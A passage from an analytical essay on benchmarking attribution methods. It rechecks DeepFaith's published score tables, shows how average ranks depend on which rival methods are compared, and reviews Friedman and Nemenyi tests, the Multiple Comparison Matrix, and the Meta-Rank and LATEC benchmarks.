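Guo and colleagues publish the score tables behind these averages. Four of the ten metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, monotonicity correlation and infidelity) correlate attributions with the effect of removing features. Guo and colleagues rewrite infidelity so that higher is better. The other six metrics use only the order of the features. They include deletion and insertion, as well as region perturbation and IROF (iterative removal of features), which remove the most important features first, as deletion does. Positive perturbation also removes the most important features first, while negative perturbation removes the least important first. Both stop once the prediction has changed significantly.

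The ranks below come from the published scores for OCT with DeiT, which are in brackets. Lower scores are better for deletion and positive perturbation.

| Metric | DeepFaith | Kernel SHAP | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 5 (0.217) | 10 (0.018) | 7 (0.047) |
| Faithfulness estimate | 10 (0.475) | 5 (0.649) | 8 (0.571) |
| Monotonicity correlation | 3 (0.897) | 2 (0.928) | 5 (0.822) |
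| Infidelity | 3 (0.089) | 8 (0.038) | 6 (0.058) |
| Insertion | 1 (0.944) | 6 (0.888) | 2 (0.921) |
| Negative perturbation | 2 (0.917) | 7 (0.853) | 4 (0.874) |
| Positive perturbation | 4 (0.368) | 1 (0.300) | 3 (0.358) |
| Deletion | 2 (0.356) | 1 (0.314) | 5 (0.397) |
| Region perturbation | 2 (0.643) | 1 (0.683) | 5 (0.599) |
| IROF | 2 (0.638) | 1 (0.678) | 5 (0.594) |
| Average of all ten | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
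| Average with the three metrics above counted once | 3.75 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

DeepFaith has the best average rank but comes first on only one metric, insertion, and tenth on another. Kernel SHAP comes first on four metrics and beats DeepFaith on six of the ten. Its average is still worse than DeepFaith's because it loses by more places than it wins by, and those margins depend on how many other methods finish in between.

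On faithfulness correlation, the difference in score between one place and the next varies widely. Kernel SHAP scores 0.018 and DeepLift SHAP 0.060, a gap of 0.042, and they are four places apart because three other methods score between them. DeepLift SHAP and DeepFaith are only one place apart, but the gap between them is 0.157, nearly four times as large.

### One measurement counted three times

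The ranks for deletion, region perturbation and IROF are identical, and not only for these three methods. The three metrics put all fifteen methods in the same order, because they're nearly the same calculation. Let p be the classifier's prediction for the whole image and m the average prediction as features disappear, most important first. Then:

- deletion = m
- region perturbation = p − m
- IROF = 1 − m/p

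Deletion and region perturbation therefore add up to p. On OCT with DeiT, the sum is between 0.994 and 0.999 for every method, so the network was almost certain of its predictions. When p is close to 1, IROF is also close to 1 − m, and here it differs from region perturbation by at most 0.006. Deletion, region perturbation and IROF are therefore effectively one measurement, which makes up three tenths of the average rank.

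Counting the repeated metric only once leaves eight metrics. DeepFaith's ranks then add up to 30, an average of 3.75, and Kernel SHAP's add up to 40, an average of 5.0. DeepFaith's lead grows from 0.8 to 1.25 because the repetition had favoured Kernel SHAP. Grad-CAM++ now ties with Kernel SHAP.

The remaining metrics still overlap. Restoring features from the most important down produces the same altered images as removing them from the least important up, so insertion and negative perturbation follow the same curve, though negative perturbation stops early. Positive perturbation likewise follows the deletion curve but stops early. If these metrics are grouped as well and each of the resulting six groups has equal weight, DeepFaith still ranks ahead of Kernel SHAP, with an average rank of 4.2 compared with 5.4.

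DeepFaith's lead is less secure on OCT with ResNet, where it ranks first on all three of the repeated metrics. Counting them once changes its average rank from 4.1 to 4.88 and LRP's from 5.4 to 5.0. Integrated Gradients, second in the published ranking, drops to 5.5. DeepFaith's lead shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.1, and LRP moves into second place.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* advises against combining mathematically related metrics in a ranking, and reports that 3 of 138 biomedical image competitions had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric. Metric names don't reliably show which metrics overlap. Stassin and colleagues found that sparseness and entropy-based complexity ranked methods almost identically in all three settings, with Kendall correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. Max-Sensitivity and its average-based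 version had correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. But pixel flipping and selectivity, which sound like two versions of one test, were significantly correlated only on CIFAR-10. Experimenters therefore need to check the correlations in their own results before averaging ranks.

### Using the overlap to check the tables

Because p is the prediction before anything is removed, it doesn't depend on the explanation method. If every method explains the same inputs, each method's deletion and region perturbation scores should add up to the same total.

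On ImageNet with EfficientNet, the sum is 0.765 for DeepFaith and between 0.692 and 0.694 for the other fourteen methods. DeepFaith ranks second on region perturbation and eighth on both deletion and IROF, although the three should agree. If its region perturbation score matched its other two, its average rank would be 5.0 instead of 4.4, and LRP would have the best average, 4.9. On the wholesale data, DeepFaith ranks first on region perturbation and last on deletion. Similar mismatches appear on ImageNet with ResNet and on the health survey. They could be copying errors, or Guo and colleagues may have scored DeepFaith on different inputs from the other methods.

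Both ties on AG News are also doubtful. With the LSTM, DeepFaith has a deletion score of 0.197 in the main comparison but 0.297 in a later table for the same explainer. The higher score gives a sum of 0.945, which is in line with the sums for seven of the eight rivals. Using it would change DeepFaith's average rank from 2.9 to 3.0, behind Gradient SHAP and occlusion. Occlusion's deletion score also looks too low by a similar amount, and correcting both scores would leave Gradient SHAP alone in first place with an average rank of 2.8.

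Occlusion and Gradient SHAP both have an insertion score of 0.811 with the transformer. If they share a rank, as methods with equal scores do on OCT with DeiT, occlusion's average rank is 2.6 instead of the published 2.7, and occlusion ranks ahead of DeepFaith.

These problems don't affect DeepFaith's large leads on OCT with EfficientNet or IMDb with the transformer, where its sums agree with those of its rivals. Guo and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the scores, since nobody could have found the problems from the average ranks alone. However, for ImageNet with DeiT, the appendix repeats the scores for OCT with EfficientNet.

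### A good rank with a negative score

On the health survey, Integrated Gradients has a respectable average rank of 2.8 among nine methods, but it appears to do worse than chance. Its faithfulness correlation is −0.173, its faithfulness estimate −0.186 and its infidelity −0.154, while random attributions would score about 0 on all three. It ranks well because the other methods do about equally badly. Guo and colleagues suggest that those methods' procedures are too complex for such a simple model. They didn't include random attributions in the comparison, so the average ranks don't show that Integrated Gradients may be worse than chance.

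The rule for ties makes Integrated Gradients' average rank look even better. On deletion, region perturbation, IROF and positive perturbation, all eight rivals have the same score, and Guo and colleagues rank each of them second. Under Demšar's rule, each would get the mean of places two to nine, which is 5.5. Applying that rule to every metric changes Integrated Gradients' average rank from 2.8 to 4.55, close to the middle value of 5.

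### What an average over settings would hide

Guo and colleagues report a separate average for each setting, which is useful because a method's rank can depend on the model being explained. On OCT, Kernel SHAP ranks 2nd of 15 with DeiT but 13th with both EfficientNet and ResNet.

| Method | DeiT | EfficientNet | ResNet | Average over the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
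| Grad-CAM | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.1 |

Grad-CAM's overall average fairly describes its results with each network, but Kernel SHAP's average of 9.1 isn't close to any of its three results. Someone explaining a DeiT network would reject Kernel SHAP based on that average, even though only DeepFaith did better with DeiT.

Kernel SHAP's ranks may also reflect the number of altered copies it was given more than the method itself. Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP ten altered copies of each input. DeepFaith's image explanations cover 196 patches, and ten predictions can't determine 196 separate weights. Saifullah and colleagues used 200 copies for the same two methods. On the wholesale data, Kernel SHAP has the worst average rank, 8.9 out of 9. That table has only seven features, which can be present or absent in 128 combinations, so exact Shapley values would have taken just 128 predictions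 per customer.

More copies would have taken more time, which is a fair consideration for a paper that also promotes speed. LIME already took 121 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph with DeiT, while the trained DeepFaith network took 3. A comparison using several different numbers of copies would have shown how much faithfulness improves with the extra time.

With so few copies, the random draw could strongly affect the attributions. Another draw might change Kernel SHAP's second place on OCT with DeiT, as well as its poor ranks with the other two networks. Guo and colleagues report no seeds or standard deviations for these scores, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in ranks comes from the network and how much from chance.

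## How the other methods in the comparison change the result

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods the experimenters included. Adding or removing one method can reverse the order of two others, even if their own scores stay the same.

Suppose the order of four methods is A, B, C, D on three datasets and B, C, D, A on two.

| Method | Places on the five datasets | Average rank, all four methods | Average rank, A and B only |
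|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | – |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.6 | – |

B has the best average ranking when all the methods are compared, but A has the best once C and D are removed. A beats B on three of the five datasets in both cases.

A method's average rank is one plus the share of datasets on which each rival beat it, added up over the rivals:

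- A: 1 + 0.4 (B) + 0.4 (C) + 0.4 (D) = 2.2
- B: 1 + 0.6 (A) + 0 (C) + 0 (D) = 1.6

The direct contest favours A by 0.2. C and D outweigh it because they beat A on two datasets and never beat B.

### Average ranks as an election

Ordering methods by average rank gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. Each voter ranks k candidates and gives k − 1 points to the first, k − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. If the datasets are voters and the methods are candidates, a method with average rank R over N datasets gets N × (k − R) points. In the example, B gets 12 points and A gets 9. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that mean win rate, a common rule on language-model leaderboards, also gives this order if there are no ties.

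The reversal violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of A and B may depend only on how each voter orders those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this condition conflicts with others that seem just as reasonable. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks. With three or more candidates, no rule that accepts every possible set of rankings can do all of the following:

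- produce one consistent order
- put A above B whenever every voter does
- satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives
- prevent any single voter from always deciding the result.

Average ranks give up independence. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmarks usually aim for a single overall order despite the theorem.

Reversals are common on real leaderboards. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two random systems from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, then added others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the existing order. As the leaderboard grew to 30 systems, this happened about 8 times on average under the Borda count and about 3 times under Copeland's rule, which counts how many other systems each system beats head to head. It never happened with mean scores, because a system's mean score doesn't depend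 on the other systems.

The voters can also be metrics, as in many explanation papers. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on history questions by accuracy, speed and answer length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

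Chatterjee and colleagues' results on German Credit give an example with explanation methods. Their average ranks put the four methods in these orders:

- complexity: combination, Anchor, LIME, SHAP
- stability: SHAP, combination, LIME, Anchor
- faithfulness: SHAP, combination, Anchor, LIME

The combination has an average rank of 1.67 and SHAP has 2.00. Without Anchor and LIME, SHAP takes the lead with 1.33 while the combination stays at 1.67, because SHAP beats the combination on two of the three metrics. This is only an illustration, since SHAP's lead on faithfulness was tiny and the rankings on all three metrics could change with a smaller pool.

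### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Demšar recommends a two-stage test for whether differences in average rank could be due to chance. With k methods and N datasets, it works as follows:

1. Rank the methods on each dataset and compute their average ranks.
2. Compute the Friedman statistic, 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (S − k(k + 1)²/4), where S is the sum of the squared average ranks. It is 0 when all the methods have the same average rank, and it grows as they spread out.
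3. Compare it with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If it falls below the threshold, stop, because there is too little evidence that any of the methods differ.
4. Otherwise, compute the Nemenyi critical difference, CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)). Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart.

The value of q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. At the 5% level, it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.728 for five and 3.102 for nine. The chi-squared approximation works best with more than ten datasets and more than five methods. Demšar prefers a corrected version of the statistic because the original is too conservative.

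For nine methods on ten datasets, the critical difference is 3.102 × √(90/60) = 3.80. A method that ranked first on every dataset wouldn't differ significantly from one with an average rank of 4.7. Using 40 datasets would halve the critical difference to 1.90, and detecting a difference of one in average rank would take 145 datasets.

A critical difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank, with a bar across each group in which no two methods differ significantly. Saifullah and colleagues use these diagrams for their document benchmark. The bars can overlap, with one joining X to Y and another joining Y to Z, even though X and Z differ significantly. Demšar interprets this to mean that there isn't enough data to tell which group Y belongs to, rather than that Y belongs to both.

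### How a tie becomes a significant difference

The Nemenyi test uses average ranks, so its result for two methods also depends on the other methods in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrates this with five invented classifiers on 20 datasets. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with their ranks in brackets.

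| Classifier | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5) | 80 (3) | 4.0 |
| B | 80 (1) | 50 (4) | 2.5 |
| C | 55 (4) | 45 (5) | 4.5 |
| D | 60 (3) | 85 (2) | 2.5 |
| E | 65 (2) | 90 (1) | 1.5 |

A and B have the same mean accuracy, and each wins on ten datasets. A test of A and B alone gives p = 1, so it provides no evidence of a difference. When all five classifiers are ranked together, the Friedman statistic is 48, far above the threshold of 9.5, and the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/120) = 1.36. The average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, so the difference is significant. This gap arises because the other three classifiers rank between A and B only on the datasets where B wins.

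The other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods, one clearly better than the other, along with three much stronger methods that nearly always took the top places. With 20 datasets, a test of the two methods alone detected the difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test on all five detected it only 4.6% of the time. Adding the stronger methods barely changed the gap between the two average ranks, but it made the gap required for significance 2.2 times as large.

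With real classifiers, the result also depended on which other methods were in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues used 54 datasets to test whether naive Bayes differs from a variant called hidden naive Bayes. Each comparison included these two and one of the ten possible pairs from five other classifiers. The difference was significant with seven of the pairs and not significant with the other three.

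The other methods can't affect a test between two methods if it uses only the scores of those two. One such test is the sign test, which counts how many datasets each method wins and compares the count with what tosses of a fair coin would produce. With ten datasets, nine wins give a two-sided p-value of 0.02, and eight give 0.11.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the wins. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two methods, then adds up the ranks of the datasets that each method won. In an example from Demšar with 14 datasets, the sums were 93 and 12. The difference was significant at the 5% level, which required the smaller sum to be 21 or less.

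The Wilcoxon test usually detects more than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically and that their sizes are comparable across datasets. That is doubtful for deletion scores, because their possible range depends on the classifier and the input.

Benavoli and colleagues still correct for the number of tests, which makes significance hard to reach with few datasets. Nine methods form 36 pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% level by 36, giving a threshold of 0.0014. With ten datasets, even a method that wins on all of them gets p = 0.002 in both tests, so no pair can reach significance. If a paper compares only its new method with the other eight, the threshold rises to 0.006. Ten wins are then enough in either test, but nine are enough only in the Wilcoxon test, and only if the one loss is among the two smallest differences.

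### Weak variants and near-duplicates

Benavoli and colleagues also describe how authors can improve a new method's position by adding weak variants of it. Suppose a paper compares method A and its variants with an existing method B. When B wins, A comes second and the variants follow. When A wins, the variants also finish ahead of B, which comes last. If A beats B on only three of ten datasets, the average ranks are:

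| Variants of A in the pool | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

With two variants, A has a better average rank than a method that beats it on seven of ten datasets. In general, with v variants, A has the better average rank if it wins on more than 1/(v + 2) of the datasets.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, reversed the ranking of two classifiers, DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, by changing what else was in the comparison. They used real results from 108 time-series datasets and simulated weaker versions of both classifiers by mixing their accuracies with those of a poorer classifier. When the comparison included the weak TS-CHIEF, the original TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of DrCIF, but not significantly. When it included the weak DrCIF instead,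 the original DrCIF ranked significantly ahead.

Explanation papers often compare several closely related methods, which can unintentionally cause the same effect. Guo and colleagues rank both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and Saifullah and colleagues rank both occlusion and Feature Ablation.

Li and Ting included two versions of DFAX in the same comparison. Over ten datasets, the versions had average deletion ranks of 1.5 and 1.6, and the next best method had 4.1. If the two versions had taken the first two places on every dataset, their averages would add up to 3.0. They add up to 3.1, so, barring ties, a competing method finished ahead of one of them only once. Including a second version therefore adds almost a full place to every competing method's average. Removing the version that averaged 1.6 would reduce the remaining version's lead over the next best method from 2.6 to between 2.0 and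 2.2.

DFAX's lead is nevertheless more convincing than a Nemenyi test would suggest. Each version of DFAX beat the runner-up on at least nine of the ten datasets, which gives p = 0.02 or lower on a sign test before any correction. On a Nemenyi test, the lead would fall short of the critical difference, which is 3.32 for eight methods on ten datasets. SHAP's average rank of 7.3 on the insertion test implies that at least eight methods were compared.

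Experimenters can reduce the effect by choosing one method from each family before they see the scores, and ranking the variants in a separate table. Deciding what counts as a family takes judgement, so it's also worth checking whether the main result changes when the variants are included.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a grid, the Multiple Comparison Matrix. Each cell compares the method in its row with the method in its column by giving:

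- the mean difference in score
- the numbers of wins, ties and losses
- the p-value from a Wilcoxon test.

The cell comparing two of their classifiers, MultiROCKET and ROCKET, shows a mean accuracy difference of 0.0119, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and p = 0.0023. Adding a third method changes none of these numbers. The grid lists methods by mean score, so the relative order of any two doesn't depend on the other methods either.

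Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues don't correct the p-values for multiple tests, because a correction would make the results depend on the pool again. The common Holm correction sorts the p-values of all the pairs and compares the smallest with the strictest threshold, so the threshold for one pair depends on the others. When Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues added different sets of four classifiers to the same original four, different pairs among the original four were significant.

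The drawback is more false positives. If nine methods were equally good, about two of the 36 pairs would, on average, differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues advise using the p-value only to describe the results on the benchmark, not to draw conclusions about new data.

A comparison of explanation methods needs a separate matrix for each metric, because an average of correlations and areas under curves has no clear meaning. Even with one metric, a dataset on which scores vary widely can determine the order of the rows. But the individual cells are useful and easy to report. Selbæk and Hammer already report most of a cell for SHAP and partial dependence, including the mean difference and the number of datasets on which SHAP won.

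### The case for average ranks

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce an order. Suppose three methods rank as follows:

- dataset 1: A, B, C
- dataset 2: B, C, A
- dataset 3: C, A, B

Method A beats method B on two of the three datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These results form a cycle, so a reader can't tell which method to choose. All three have an average rank of 2.0, and treating them as tied is sensible.

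*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko et al.) reports a real cycle. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics (accuracy, speed and answer length). A search over sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

Cycles were rarer in the tests on 83 selected sets of models. Pairwise comparisons gave a consistent order every time with three accuracy metrics, and 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Papers on explanation methods that combine faithfulness, robustness and complexity are probably closer to the second case, because those metrics often disagree.

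Average ranks never produce cycles. They also need only one number per method, and readers can understand them without any statistics.

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) prefer, in principle, the Kemeny consensus to the order by average rank. The Kemeny consensus is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on the individual datasets. For the five datasets at the start of this section, it is A, B, C, D, with six disagreements, while the order by average rank is B, A, C, D, with seven. A method that beats every other head to head, as A does here, always comes first in the Kemeny consensus.

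Finding this order can be impractical with many methods, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation. A computer can easily find the exact order for the nine to fifteen methods in a typical explanation paper, but that order can still change when methods are added to or removed from the comparison.

Rank-based orders hold up better when some scores are unreliable. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 tasks and corrupted some of them so that the worst systems scored best. Corrupting between two and five tasks badly distorted the order by mean score. When they instead applied the Borda count within each task and then across tasks, it took 10 or 11 corrupted tasks to distort the order as much.

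Gordienko and colleagues found a similar advantage in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They calculated how many of the 57 subjects in the language-model test MMLU a developer would have to train on to put a model first. The median was 16 subjects under mean score and 44.5 under mean win rate. Average ranks therefore offer some protection against inflated scores, but not against adding extra methods to the comparison. The developers of HELM, a set of language-model benchmarks, used mean score instead of mean win rate for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are compared.

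The best theoretical defence of average rankings is that the independence condition is too strict. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that it stops a voting rule from accounting for how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Under his weaker condition, a third candidate can affect the order of two others only by moving into or out of the space between them in a voter's ranking, as Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) explains. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several standard ones. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters, which is the relevant case here because a benchmark has a finite number of datasets.

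By this argument, C and D matter when choosing between A and B in the opening example. They rank between B and A on the two datasets where B wins, which suggests that B beats A by a wide margin there.

This argument works well for elections, where it's hard to measure how strongly voters feel. It's weaker for benchmarks, because experimenters already have the scores and can report the margins. Differences in rank can also be a poor guide to margins, as they were in Guo and colleagues' results for OCT with DeiT. The number of methods between A and B also depends on how many similar methods the experimenters chose to include.

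## How much rankings change between settings

The order of two methods can change when experimenters add a third, or when they keep the same methods but switch to another dataset or classifier. The more rankings change between datasets and classifiers, the less a practitioner can learn from a ranking made with somebody else's data. One well-tested setting is enough if rankings hardly change, but if they change a lot, a ranking on ImageNet is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on satellite images.

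Duan and colleagues conclude from a large image benchmark that rankings can differ greatly between settings, but Klein and colleagues conclude from another that rankings typically generalise well across datasets and architectures.

### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. For k methods without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) / (k(k² − 1))

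It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for random ones.

Krippendorff's alpha compares any number of rankings at once:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For ranks without ties, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the ranks that the same method gets in two different rankings. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ranks in the whole table.

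An invented example has four methods in three settings:

| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.8 between settings 1 and 2, −0.4 between 1 and 3, and 0 between 2 and 3, for an average of 0.13. The observed disagreement is 2.17 and the expected disagreement is 2.73, so alpha is 0.21. Neither the average nor alpha shows that settings 1 and 2 produce similar rankings while setting 3 differs from both.

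For N untied rankings of k methods with an average correlation of r, alpha equals r + (1 − r)/(Nk). With hundreds of rankings, alpha and the average correlation are practically equal.

### Meta-Rank: 26 test cases

Duan and colleagues' benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight methods that all use gradients or a related backward pass: plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LRP, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. The last two discard negative signals during the backward pass.

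The benchmark covers 13 of the 24 possible pairings of four datasets with six convolutional networks. For each pair, Duan and colleagues remove pixels in two orders. One order removes the most important pixels first, which is a deletion test, scored here by the network's accuracy. The other removes the least important first, which should keep accuracy high for longer, so a larger area under the accuracy curve is better. The 13 pairs and two removal orders make 26 cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

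The study measures agreement between rankings on the part of the benchmark that tests every network on every dataset. The networks are ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19, and the datasets are NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial images), Food-101 (food photographs) and ImageNet. The study calls a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changes | What stays the same | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
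| Dataset | Network and removal order | 18 | 5 |
| Network | Dataset and removal order | 18 | 2 |
| Removal order | Dataset and network | 9 | 0 |

The only two strong correlations between networks' rankings are between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each removal order. Individual methods' ranks change a lot between settings. When the most important pixels are removed first, LRP ranks last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but much higher with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation does very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but ranks third from last on Food-101 with the same network.

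The threshold of 0.8 is hard to reach with only eight methods. If two rankings differ only in that the first and fourth methods are swapped, their correlation is 0.79, which is just too low to count as strong. With 17 methods, the same swap would leave a correlation of 0.98. The counts in the table therefore show that the order often changes, but not that it changes completely.

Duan and colleagues also checked whether a better way of removing pixels would restore agreement. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours, and its inventors had found that the two removal orders then gave similar rankings. In four of the 26 cases, two with ResNet-18 on aerial images and two with Inception-v4 on food, ROAD produced no strong correlation between any two rankings. Its earlier success may have depended on the datasets and networks its inventors used.

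Rankings agreed closely within one training run. For ResNet-18 on the aerial images, Duan and colleagues saved the network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The final ranking was almost the same as those at 100 and 150 epochs, and slightly less similar to the one at 50. The exact stopping point therefore matters little to the ranking. But these checkpoints share their starting weights and most of their training, so they don't show whether a network trained from a different seed would give the same ranking.

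### A leaderboard made from conflicting rankings

Duan and colleagues respond to the inconsistency by combining all 26 rankings into one score per method. They calculate it as follows:

1. For each pair of methods, find P, the share of cases in which one beats the other.
2. Convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A method that wins 18 of 26 cases has log-odds of 0.81, and one that wins 13 has log-odds of 0.
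3. Find scores for the eight methods such that the difference between any two scores equals their log-odds.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 |
| Plain gradients | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Eight scores usually can't satisfy all 28 pairwise equations exactly, and Duan and colleagues don't say how they solve them. If they use least squares, the natural choice, each score would be the sum of a method's log-odds against its rivals, divided by eight. Meta-Rank would then resemble the average rank, which adds up shares of losses instead of log-odds, and both would depend on which methods are in the pool.

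The scores add up to zero, so a negative score only means that a method did worse than the others on average. Plain gradients could score −0.05 and still be much better than random attributions.

The formula also fails when a method wins every case against a rival, because the log-odds are then infinite. With least squares and natural logarithms, a method that won at least one case against each rival couldn't score below −2.8. Deconvolution's score of −3.97 suggests that it lost all 26 cases to at least one method. If so, its score depends on the number used in place of infinity.

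The gap between the top two methods, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, is 0.25, which corresponds to one beating the other in about 56% of cases, or 14 or 15 of the 26. That is a poor reason to prefer gradient × input in a new setting. The gap between either method and deconvolution is far more informative.

The leaderboard also reflects a particular mixture of 26 cases. Ten use the aerial images and four use Places-365. Half use one removal order and half use the other, even though the two orders never agreed strongly. The methods at the top are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about their own setting, but anyone with a trained network and some images can learn more by testing the top three on them.

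### LATEC: nine settings for each data type

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, covers three kinds of visual data: images, volumes such as three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. For each kind, it uses three datasets and three networks. Two of the networks are convolutional or similar, and the third is a transformer. The image datasets are ImageNet, OCT retina scans and RESISC45, an aerial collection that Duan and colleagues also use. The image networks are ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0 and DeiT.

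The paper's 7,560 combinations count methods and metrics as well as settings, and each kind of data has only nine settings. Three of the 17 methods use attention and work only on transformers, so images account for 3 × (14 + 14 + 17) × 20 = 2,700 combinations. Volumes account for another 2,700. Point clouds account for 2,160, because Klein and colleagues leave out Grad-CAM and two related methods there.

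They get from scores to ranks in six steps:

1. Score 50 inputs for every combination of dataset, network, method and metric.
2. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Take the median of the 50 scores.
4. Average the medians over all the datasets and networks for that kind of data.
5. Rank the methods once on each metric.
6. Summarise each method's ranks within a metric family by their mean, median and standard deviation.

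The procedure averages over settings before ranking, then averages ranks over metrics. The median limits the influence of a few extreme inputs. These are the results for faithfulness on images for five of the methods:

| Method | Mean rank of 17 | Median rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift SHAP | 4.8 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10 | 5.1 |
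| LRP | 12.5 | 14 | 4.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 16 | 2.9 |

The standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree about a method. Occlusion, for example, ranks from 2nd to 16th depending on the metric. The standard deviation does not show how much rankings change between settings, because Klein and colleagues average the results across datasets and networks before ranking the methods.

It is also unclear how the scores were rescaled. In a flow chart in the appendix, Klein and colleagues rescale the 50 scores of each combination separately. That would erase much of the difference between methods, since a method scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 and one scoring between 0.1 and 0.2 would both end up with scores from 0 to 1. Elsewhere in the appendix, they say they normalise by metric and dataset, which would preserve the difference. Anyone reproducing the ranking would need to check which the code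 does.

Klein and colleagues rank methods separately by dataset and by architecture, and conclude that a method chosen for one dataset or network can transfer to others if the data aren't too different. They name two exceptions, LRP and the Grad-CAM family. On images, Grad-CAM++ ranks 4th of 14 for faithfulness on the convolutional networks but 14th of 17 on DeiT, or 11th among the 14 methods that run on both. The top of the ranking changes less, with Expected Gradients first on both and DeepLift SHAP second among the shared methods.

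### Between images and point clouds

Klein and colleagues find much larger changes between kinds of data. LIME has the worst mean faithfulness rank on images, 14.7 out of 17, and the best on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14. DeepLift SHAP has the best mean rank on images, 4.8, but its mean rank on point clouds is 8.2. For the 14 methods that run on both, the Spearman correlation between the published mean ranks on images and on point clouds is about −0.1, so the image ranking is almost no use for predicting the point-cloud ranking.

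Klein and colleagues attribute LIME's improvement to the lower dimensionality of point clouds. This is hard to reconcile with their setup. Like Guo and colleagues, they gave LIME only ten altered copies of each input, even though a point cloud has 1,024 points, each treated as a feature. They also didn't include random attributions, so readers can't check whether any method beat chance on point clouds.

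In the volume results, three faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation and monotonicity correlation, rank all 17 methods identically, although the same metrics often disagree on images. LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM rank third to eighth, in the order the paper lists them. The most likely explanation is that the scores were tied or missing and the software kept the listed order. These three metrics make up more than a quarter of the volume averages.

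It is still plausible that rankings change between data types, because the features, the networks and the meaning of "removing" a feature also change. But all three kinds of data in LATEC are visual, so its results don't show how well a ranking on images would hold for tabular data or text.

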